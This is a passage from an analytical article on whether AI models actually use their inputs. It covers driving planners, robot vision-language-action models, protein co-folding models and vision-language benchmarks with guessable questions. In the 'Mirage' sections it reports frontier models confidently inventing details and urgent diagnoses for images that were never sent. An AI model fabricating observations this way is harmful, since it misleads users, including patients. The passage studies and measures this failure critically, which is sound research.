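Later benchmarks are designed to make this shortcut less useful. *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates the proposed path for a few seconds and scores its safety, comfort and progress instead of its distance from the human driver's path. It also leaves out scenes that a car can handle by keeping a constant velocity. Its second version adds traffic that reacts to the car. Bench2Drive tests in a closed loop, where each action changes the next camera images. However, *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that VAD and similar planners are still evaluated mainly by open-loop path error and collision rate on nuScenes.

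Removing the speed shortcut can leave others. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, took DrivoR, a leading planner on NAVSIM, and replaced its camera input with stored impressions of earlier drives past the same spot. These memories contain the layout of the road but nothing about the present traffic, so they are null inputs for the traffic and informative ones for the road. The NAVSIM scores, out of 100, were:

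| Planner | What it receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ego status | 66.4 |
| DrivoR without cameras | Ego status | 72.9 |
| DrivoR with memories | Ego status and earlier drives | 91.1 |
| DrivoR | Ego status and cameras | 93.7 |

Ego status alone is no longer enough, as NAVSIM's designers intended. But replacing the camera input with memories of the place recovers 18.2 of the 20.8 points that cameras add to DrivoR. A planner that cannot see other cars avoids most collisions by driving cautiously, especially where traffic is usually dense. Ego status also helps, because a car that is already braking at the start of a four-second test probably has a reason to stop. The same replacement caused a much larger drop on Bench2Drive, which has longer routes and harder situations.

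The choice between open-loop and closed-loop testing also affects how important the camera appears. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and text into movements. Its text prompt included the car's speed and its motion over the last three seconds. In open-loop testing on nuScenes, the path error was 0.311 metres with real images, 0.323 with Gaussian noise and 0.333 with no image. In a closed-loop simulation of dangerous situations, the safety score fell from 1.555 with real images to 1.471 with noise and 1.328 with no image, the last a drop of about 15%.

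Even the larger loss is hard to interpret, because the model already crashed in 76.6% of runs with real images and had little room to get worse. Shuffling blocks of the encoded image raised the safety score to 1.680, so a change as small as the one caused by noise may be due to chance. Reducing the image resolution by 90% gave stronger evidence that the model uses its camera. The score dropped to 1.066, well below the score with no image at all, whereas a model that ignored the images would have scored the same in both cases.

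### An obstacle that the planner detects and hits

A network can also extract the right information from an input and then give it too little weight. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found this in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle in the lane. When there was an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

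The experimenters then trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal representation of the images to test whether it encoded the obstacle. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the classifier would rank them correctly 99.8% of the time, so the visual part of the network had encoded the obstacle. The part that generates paths was also able to brake. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position and, without retraining anything, pushed the path away from it during generation, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%.

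Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the driving model's planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This imbalance mostly disappeared for steering, where the model relied on its cameras much more. The model's written reasoning had even less effect on how far it planned to drive. In one experiment, turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

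Alpamayo-1.5 therefore falls between planners A and B. In a closed-loop test with 24 scenes in which the car ahead stopped and the model had to brake, it drove about 2 metres per second slower than in a run where the other car kept going, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 scenes. A tester who checked only whether the output changed would have recorded a response to the hazard. To judge whether the response is adequate, the tester has to compare how much the output changes with how much it should change.

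Vision-language models can also rely more on a supplied speed than on what the images show. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave such models a correct or false hint about the car's current speed. Correct hints improved the models' speed estimates, while false hints made them worse than random guessing, which suggests that the models didn't use the images to check the hints.

### Robots that carry out the old instruction

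In robotics, the ignored input is often the language. Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Many score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, which vary the objects' positions, the objects themselves, the goal, or the number of steps.

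*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered these tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by about 62 percentage points on average, but rewording the instruction lowered it by only 25. For OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, rewording lowered it by 15.6 points. Some of the new wordings were hard, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate, so the smaller losses from rewording looked like a sign of good language understanding.

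Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the models might understand the rewordings, pick out a few keywords, or not use the language. The keyword explanation was unlikely, because replacing the names of objects with descriptions had little effect. To test the third explanation, they left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on the object suite, and they report a significant loss only on the long tasks.

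Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, repeated the blank-instruction test and published the success rates for three models:

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | Given | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
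| π0 | Removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

In this table, OpenVLA-OFT loses far more on the goal suite than on the long tasks, which doesn't match what Fei and colleagues report. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but the pattern in the table fits the design of the suites. In the goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so the picture doesn't show which one to do. A robot that always carried out the same task would succeed 10% of the time, almost exactly the rate that OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 achieve. In the object suite, the picture is a side input that reveals the task.

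OpenVLA-OFT thus uses the instruction only when the scene alone is not enough. The instruction raises its success on the goal suite from 10% to 98%, so Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong for this model. But the small drop in its success when instructions are reworded on the other suites is weak evidence of how well it understands language.

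Fei and colleagues tested counterfactual instructions by keeping the scene the same and changing the target named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the robot went for the original object, which suggests that it ignored the change rather than understanding the new instruction and lacking the skill to carry it out.

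Fang and colleagues counted both outcomes across a larger set of new instructions:

| Model | Did the new task | Did the old training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

They also removed the old target from some scenes. With the same instructions, the average success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Part of the failure therefore came from the presence of the familiar object, not from a lack of skill.

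π0 is a useful warning about reading too much into the blank-instruction test. It lost far more than the other two models when its instruction disappeared, so it appeared to depend most on language. Yet it followed fewer than one in ten of the new instructions. Its heavy loss may partly reflect a bad reaction to a missing instruction, which it never met in training.

### Black pictures and missing objects

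The cameras matter much more to these robots. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the camera images, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the camera that overlooks the scene and left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. This helps explain why some models had seemed robust to changes in lighting, since those changes mainly affected the overview camera and the wrist camera gave the models a second input.

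A robot can depend on its camera images without using them to find the object. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took the salad dressing out of a scene and asked the robot to pick it up. The robot reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made nearly the same movements as before and picked up the salad dressing. *LIBERO-PRO* calls this apparent stability under changes to objects and instructions "illusory robustness".

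These two cases are single demonstrations, but Zhou and colleagues also moved target objects by measured amounts. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 did so at about 0.4. The models seem to use the images to recognise a familiar scene, then largely repeat a memorised movement. The all-black test could not reveal this, because a model that reacts strongly to losing an input may still be relying on the wrong features of it.

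### Do newer robot models follow instructions?

Results from 2026 are mixed for instructions about what to do. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions of π0 and π0.5 and tested them on LIBERO with damaged instructions. A blank instruction lowered π0's success rate from 94% to 25% and π0.5's from 95% to 50%, and "Do something" had a similar effect. Putting the words in random order made almost no difference to π0.5's success rate and lowered π0's by about five points. Both models evidently use the words, but for these tasks familiar words are enough even in random order.

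Retraining a model without language can show how much a set of tasks requires language. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained on pictures alone succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same type of model trained with instructions. The tasks and scenes closely resembled the training data, so the model could usually tell from the scene what to do.

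Following advice on how to do a task is harder still. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts by five models, two of them designed to follow instructions better. For each failure, another AI model watched the video and wrote a short correction, such as where to grasp the object. The researchers then reran the attempt from the same starting point with either the correction or the opposite advice. A model that follows advice should do better with the correction than with its opposite.

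None of the five models succeeded significantly more often, in the statistical sense, with the correction than with its opposite. Across the three general models, 12.8% of the failed attempts succeeded with the correction and 11.8% with its opposite. For the two models built for instruction following, the rates were 6.8% and 3.4%, or about 20 successes against 10. That difference may be real, but there are too few successes to be sure. Trying again with a different random seed worked best for every model, though this comparison is less fair to the corrections because the corrected runs kept the seed that had already led to failure.

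Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data, where a single instruction usually covers a whole recording. The text stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and carries an object, so little in the data links particular words to particular movements. When they retrained models with separate descriptions for each part of a recording, the robot moved in the direction a correction called for in about 84% of the evaluated attempts, compared with about 53% for the original models and 50% by chance.

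However, success on the tasks did not consistently rise. This is the reverse of the problem with noise tests, since the output began to respond to the input but the score hardly changed. The researchers therefore built new tasks in which success depends on the instruction, which might, for example, describe a path around a transparent barrier. No model, including the retrained ones, followed such instructions reliably.

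*LA4VLA* (2026) proposes the reverse test, which keeps an instruction that names a simple direction, such as left or down, but removes the image or replaces it with a mismatched or conflicting one. If the robot's direction changes with the image, the robot is probably following visual cues instead of the instruction. Measuring direction also avoids the difficulty with success rates, because the robot can move in the right direction and still fail the task.

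A model that repeats a learned movement can seem able to handle new objects, as long as the movement happens to work. Xu (2026) tested this in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* by making familiar containers heavier, as if full, and indicating the change in the instruction or the picture. One mug's weight rose from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. Most of the six models lifted the heavier objects much as they had lifted the originals, and their success rates fell. Three did change their movements, but in response to the new words or pixels, and none slowed down for heavier objects as people do.

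### Proteins with a ruined binding site

The same question arises in biochemistry, where a model's side information can be the rest of a molecule. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shape of a protein and the position of a ligand, a small molecule that attaches to the protein. Drug designers care about this because many drugs are ligands. Particular amino acids hold the ligand in place in a pocket called the binding site.

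Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the amino acids in this pocket and left the rest of the protein unchanged. They did so in three ways:

- replacing them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so removes most of the contacts that held the ligand
- replacing them with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket
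- replacing each one with an amino acid of dissimilar properties

The first test used CDK2, a protein that binds the molecule ATP. With the amino acids in the binding pocket changed to glycine, all four models still put ATP in its usual position. With phenylalanine instead, two models kept ATP entirely inside the pocket, and some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The models had trained on the CDK2 structure and might have memorised it, so a second test used a protein that was not in the training data. Three of the four models placed that protein's ligand in nearly the same position after every change.

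They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. Under each of the three changes, more than half of the pairs it had originally predicted correctly kept the same ligand position. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original position, compared with 78% for the unaltered proteins.

As with the robot that reached for a missing bottle, the models probably recognised the overall protein and put the ligand where it usually goes. The evidence is strongest for phenylalanine, which fills the pocket and leaves no room for the ligand. With glycine, the ligand still fits, so the usual position is less clearly wrong. Masters and colleagues inferred from chemistry that the ligands should leave the pocket, but did not test the altered proteins in a laboratory. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, even if it would no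 longer bind at all.

The models also didn't ignore chemical changes altogether. In another experiment, the researchers added methyl groups one by one to a sugar, which made it bulkier and less able to form the bonds that held it in place. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first addition. AlphaFold 3 shifted it gradually as more groups were added, while Boltz-1 still placed the fully altered sugar close to the original site.

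## Is the fault in the model or in the benchmark?

A vision-language model that answers half of a test's questions correctly without the pictures may have learned to ignore pictures, or the questions may be so easy to guess that a model which reads pictures perfectly would do almost as well without them. Results like this depend a lot on the test. On LIBERO, the robot model OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed its instructions for one suite of tasks but mostly failed without them on another.

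The null score alone cannot show whether the model or the benchmark is at fault, because it measures how much the model gets from the side input, here the written question. To blame the model, a tester needs evidence that it fails to use the picture when the question is not enough. Blaming the benchmark requires evidence that the text contains the answers, which a tester can get without examining the model.

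### Baselines that never receive the full input

Researchers were already checking datasets this way before today's vision-language models. The answers in VQA, an early collection of questions about photographs, were strongly biased. According to *A survey on VQA* (2021), "2" was correct for 39% of the questions that began with "How many". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) addressed the bias by pairing almost every question with a second, similar picture that had a different answer, so that a model could not get both right from the question alone. Existing models did poorly on the new pairs, evidently because they had learned the bias in their training data.

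In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. On SNLI, the best-known dataset, their classifier was right 69.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label was right 34.3% of the time. Their classifiers beat that baseline on six of ten datasets. On one of those six, the classifier scored 86.6%, above the best published result for systems that read both sentences (80.6%).

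The clues in SNLI came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. To contradict it, a worker wrote that she was *not* taking money for them. To write a neutral hypothesis, one that might or might not be true, a worker added that she was providing for her family. A classifier can learn that "not" suggests a contradiction and that a motive suggests a neutral hypothesis, without seeing the premise.

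These classifiers never saw a premise, in training or at the test, so their success is evidence about the dataset and not about any model that reads both sentences. Such clues can also survive when a dataset is reused. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) further trained Llama 3.2 Vision on a version of SNLI that keeps the hypotheses but replaces each premise with the photograph it described. The model then chose the right label 83.3% of the time and wrote explanations that closely resembled human ones. Its explanations were about as close to human ones when it had only limited vision.

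### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found evidence of both faults when they tested the leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They first wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of twenty categories, and sent them to the models without any pictures. For example, they asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". Each model, on average, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

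The invented details were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of 98 people. When asked to name the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer.

To calculate the rate, Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 check each response for any mention of a missing picture or any sign of uncertainty, and counted all other responses as mirages. That count may include some general answers that describe no picture, and it leaves out invented descriptions that contain a hedge. The rate also depends on the prompt, and rose to 90–100% for most models when they were given an ordinary instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

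In a separate experiment, they asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose missing medical images of five kinds, 200 times each. The model diagnosed a disease more often than it reported a normal finding or refused to answer, and some of these diseases, such as a heart attack or melanoma, would call for urgent treatment. The prompt stated that one image was attached, as the software around a model might do after a failed upload. The experiment therefore does not show how often the model diagnoses missing images when nothing suggests that one is attached.

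A model that describes a picture it was never given has a fault, regardless of the benchmark. But this fault doesn't show that the model misreads real pictures. Whisper, for example, produces text from silence but still transcribes speech accurately.

### How much of the score remains

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the pictures or video frames, and defined

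mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures

Each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy on average across the benchmarks. The average across models varied more by benchmark, from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top. The prompts for the multiple-choice image benchmarks required the models to select one answer, so these figures are weak evidence about whether a model would have declined to answer if it could.

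The ratio has no correction for guessing. VQA-RAD, one of the six, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. If a model is right 75% of the time with the scans and flips a coin without them, its mirage score is 50 / 75 = 67%, though it has learned nothing from the text. A fairer ratio subtracts the chance level c from both scores:

corrected ratio = (accuracy without pictures − c) / (accuracy with pictures − c)

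The study gives enough figures to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscopy, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers university subjects. The table assumes a chance level of 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five answer options, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four.

| Benchmark | Model | With pictures | Without | Mirage score | Corrected |
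|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
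| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Every model still does much better than guessing, so the text of all three benchmarks contains clues. But the corrected ratios are considerably lower, and for Gemini-3-Pro most of the score above chance depends on the pictures.

Two rows also contradict one of the study's main claims, that in every pairing the accuracy without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without pictures and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without pictures and gained 39.9 points. The experiments may have used different prompts, and Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised this model's accuracy without pictures on both benchmarks.

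### Told to guess

With the images removed, GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when it was told they were missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without being told in 23 of the 30 subjects and lower in 5. If the prompts made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model relies on obvious clues when told to guess, and also exploits hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had a picture. That is possible, but the guessing prompt also included an instruction to write down a reason. A test that changed one phrase at a time would show which change lowered the score.

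The questions and options were the same in both runs, so the higher score is the better estimate of how much the text reveals, whatever explains the difference. A benchmark designer who looks for guessable questions by telling a model to guess will therefore miss some of them.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The clearest evidence against a benchmark in the study by Asadi and colleagues comes from a model that cannot process images. The benchmark, ReXVQA, has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5, a language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the questions and answers, without the X-rays. On a private test set, it outscored all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. It also wrote explanations that could be hard to tell from the official ones.

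This is a hypothesis-only baseline on a larger scale, and it supports the same conclusion. The questions and options in ReXVQA contain patterns that reveal many of the answers. It doesn't follow that the model has learned more about chest X-rays than a radiologist. The model was trained on 100,000 similar questions, while the radiologists had no chance to learn how the questions were written.

### Knowledge or patterns in the questions

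A model can answer without the picture because it knows something about the world or because it has learned regularities in the test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) separates the two. It divides a benchmark's questions into five parts, trains a text-only model on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. The model's score before this training reflects what it already knew, and the gain after training reflects patterns it could learn from the other questions.

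The training raised the score on VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, by 17.9 points. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". The score on CV-Bench rose by 13.1 points. In its questions about which object is closer to the camera, books were the closer object in 60 cases out of 64. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, the training made almost no difference (−0.7 points), although GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without pictures. The clues in MMMU seem to come mainly from general knowledge, which fits the paper's finding that larger language models do better on MMMU without pictures.

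An ordinary test without pictures can miss patterns that a model could learn from the text. Before training, the text-only model scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had selected questions that need the picture. Both scores are close to guessing. After training, the model gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

How the designers write the wrong options also matters. For *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn experts' questions about microscope images into multiple choice. GPT-4o got 93% right without the images, because many wrong options were too vague or general biology was enough to rule them out. Burgess and colleagues therefore built a program that rewrites questions to remove such shortcuts. With images, the best model they tested scored 53% on the final version. By the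 time of the Mirage study, GPT-5.1 could answer 44% of that version correctly without images.

A model's use of other knowledge in place of a picture is sometimes acceptable. Doctors also use the case history, so a test of diagnosis may reasonably include one. Relying on such knowledge becomes a problem when somebody presents the score as a measure of how well the model reads images.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

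Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a set of models. It runs each model on the benchmark without pictures and removes every question that at least one model gets right. An optional step also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer, but Asadi and colleagues did not use it for their results. The models are then tested on the remaining questions with the pictures restored.

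The filter left about a quarter of each benchmark, and most scores fell:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

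The MMMU-Pro results are good evidence that these models use pictures. All three had failed all 428 questions without the pictures, but with them they answered 67% to 73% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This part of the study favours the models, although Marcus called the study "damning" in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

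The low scores on MicroVQA are much harder to interpret, because the filter removes many questions by luck. Imagine three models that know nothing and guess independently among five options. The chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

so B-Clean would discard about half of a benchmark whose text contained no clues whatever. With four options the figure is 57.8%. It also grows with the number of models: ten guessers would eliminate 89% of the five-option questions. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which models take part, and they advise against treating the new scores as absolute.

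The number of questions left also shows how much the models' successes overlapped. If the text gave away one fixed set of answers and the models guessed at the rest, they would mostly succeed on the same questions and many would remain. If their successes had nothing to do with each other, far fewer would remain. The two extremes follow from the models' scores without pictures:

| Benchmark | Left if one fixed set gives its answers away | Actually left | Left if successes are unrelated |
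|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 398 | 240 | 219 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 721 | 514 | 354 |
| MMMU-Pro | 512 | 428 | 252 |

On MMMU-Pro the models got many of the same questions right, so the benchmark probably has a group of questions with obvious answers. On MicroVQA their correct answers overlapped hardly any more than those of unrelated guessers with the same scores would. The text of most MicroVQA questions may rule out an option or two, or each model may be picking up on different clues. In either case, the 240 surviving questions are largely the ones that all three models happened to miss, so the group is not free of clues.

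Selecting questions this way can push a score below chance. Suppose a model reads the picture correctly for 15% of the surviving questions and falls back on its earlier guess for the others. The filter kept only questions for which that guess was wrong, so the model scores 15%, while random choice would score 20%. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is 37 correct answers out of 240, where random choice would give about 48. The shortfall is 1.8 standard errors, so it might be luck, but the selection would also produce a shortfall like this. The two Gemini models score just above 20%.

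The filter also keeps any question whose official answer is wrong, because a sensible guess will not match it. If 5% of MicroVQA's questions had this error, those 52 questions could make up as much as a fifth of the remaining 240.

A second run without pictures on the surviving questions would give a better baseline than 20%. The models ran with randomness switched on, so they would get some of these questions right the second time. The gap between that score and the score with pictures would be free of the selection effect.

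The changes in ranking that Asadi and colleagues report are small. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place. They ended up 10 questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and 5 apart on MMMU-Pro, gaps that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1 had led Gemini-2.5-Pro by eight points on the full MMMU-Pro, and the disappearance of that lead is a more solid finding.

Other filters are less sensitive to lucky guesses. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question only if a group of models averages at least two-thirds accuracy on it without the picture. Nine models guessing independently among five options would reach that level on about 0.3% of questions. But the rule fails to remove questions that only one or two strong models can answer from the text.

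Brown and colleagues filtered VSI-Bench by hand, using statistics of its answers, and dropped 54% of the questions. As a control, which B-Clean lacks, they also removed the same number at random. For a model trained on similar questions, filtering raised the advantage of having the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left it at 12.4 on average, so the increase depended on which questions were removed. On MMMU, removing the 100 most suspicious questions had no more effect than removing 100 at random.

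### How a guessable dataset produces a model that invents

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, connect the two faults through training. Let A be the answer, V the picture and Q the question. They compare the lowest average loss that a model can reach if it ignores the picture with the lowest it can reach if it uses it:

loss without the picture − loss with the picture = I(A; V | Q)

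The right-hand side measures how much information the picture adds once the question is known. It is the conditional version of usable information, with no limit on the type of predictor. If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" 90% of the time, the picture can lower the loss by at most 0.47 bits. With four equally likely answers, it can lower the loss by up to 2 bits. Training on guessable questions therefore does little to make a model use the picture.

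Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models on ten kinds of material, from X-rays to scanned documents, and found that the picture added between 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

Their second argument, which resembles the extrapolation view, is that training never includes a missing or wrong picture, so it doesn't determine how the model responds to one. They propose that the model answers as if it had the most likely picture for the question. Pictures usually enter a dataset because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why the invented scans contained so many diseases.

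If that is right, adding the missing examples should help. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to match questions with their pictures, then showed them each question with its own picture, a blank, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of another kind. The models were supposed to decline unless the picture belonged to the question. On new questions, the rate of mirages fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. On MMStar, which was not used in the training, the rate fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy with the proper pictures stayed within one point. So the mirages did not come from an inability to read pictures.

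The drawback is that the models sometimes decline when the picture is fine. Across four training runs of the same model, this happened for 3.5% to 25% of valid pictures.

No one appears to have published a rerun of the Mirage tests on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether their developers have already made a similar change.

### Two failures inside the model?

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) argues that a mirage can arise in two ways. With a textual bias, the model infers the answer from the question and ignores the picture. With a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of something it has not been shown and answers from that. Rewriting a benchmark's questions could prevent the first kind but not the second.

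They looked for evidence in the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. Each model answered every question with and without the picture. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, the response *with* the picture counted as mirage-like. If the model said without the picture that it could not answer, the response counted as grounded. To prevent the wording from giving the label away, they rephrased each question four times and looked for cases where one version led to a mirage-like response and another to a grounded one. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two from the model's activity, and a simple text classifier to do so from the words of the response:

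| Benchmark | Ovis: activity | Ovis: words | Qwen: activity | Qwen: words | Mirage-like cases that need the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% | 98% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% | 58% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% | 50% |

Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows whether another AI model judged that a person would need the picture to answer. On VQA-RAD, mirages nearly always concerned questions judged to need the picture, and the activity was easiest to classify. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that VQA-RAD mostly produces spurious images, while the other two benchmarks produce a mixture, which blurs the signal. In line with this, the question text made Ovis more confident of the correct answer on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but less confident on VQA-RAD.

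The labels are a weak point because a model can give the same answer with and without a scan either by ignoring the scan or by using it and reaching the answer it would have guessed anyway. The classifier may be detecting agreement between the scan and the guess.

A second type of classifier reached 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD, but that figure is less impressive than it looks because the classifier's input was closely tied to the label. The input was the difference between the model's activity with and without the picture, averaged partly over the words of the response. The label depended on how similar the two responses were, so a small difference in activity would almost automatically go with a mirage-like label.

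Ben-Levi and colleagues also detected no signal in the parts of the models that process the picture before it reaches the language model. If false images exist, they seem to form later. The researchers present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis and say confirming it would require changing the internal activity and seeing how the answers change.

### "None of the above" as the right answer

Most benchmarks force a model to choose an answer even when the picture is blank. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) added the option "none of the above" to questions about breast X-rays. The two tasks were to grade breast density from A to D and to assign a BI-RADS category, a standard code from 0 to 6 for what the X-ray shows and what should happen next. The researchers replaced the X-ray with a grey image or an unrelated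 photograph, or removed it, and counted "none of the above" as correct in all three cases.

The wording is the same template for every patient, so the question cannot reveal the answer. Without the X-ray, a model could not be expected to beat the chance level, which is 59.4% for BI-RADS questions and 42.6% for density questions in the main dataset. Any failure here is therefore the model's and not the result of guessable questions. The table shows how often four open models chose "none of the above":

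| Model | BI-RADS: real X-ray | BI-RADS: no valid X-ray | Density: real X-ray | Density: no valid X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% | 33.2% | 81.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% | 0.0% | 75.3% |

The rejection rates on invalid cases can't be interpreted without the rate on real X-rays. Qwen2-VL declined 91.7% of the invalid BI-RADS cases, but it also rejected all the options for 62.8% of the real X-rays, where one of them was correct. InternVL3 responded much more to the loss of the X-ray. MedGemma, which had medical training, assigned a BI-RADS category to every blank image and every unrelated photograph.

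The scoring is a little harsh for BI-RADS, because category 0 means the assessment is incomplete and needs more images, which would be a defensible answer to a blank image. But the density scale has no such category, and MedGemma still graded the density of 87% of the invalid images.

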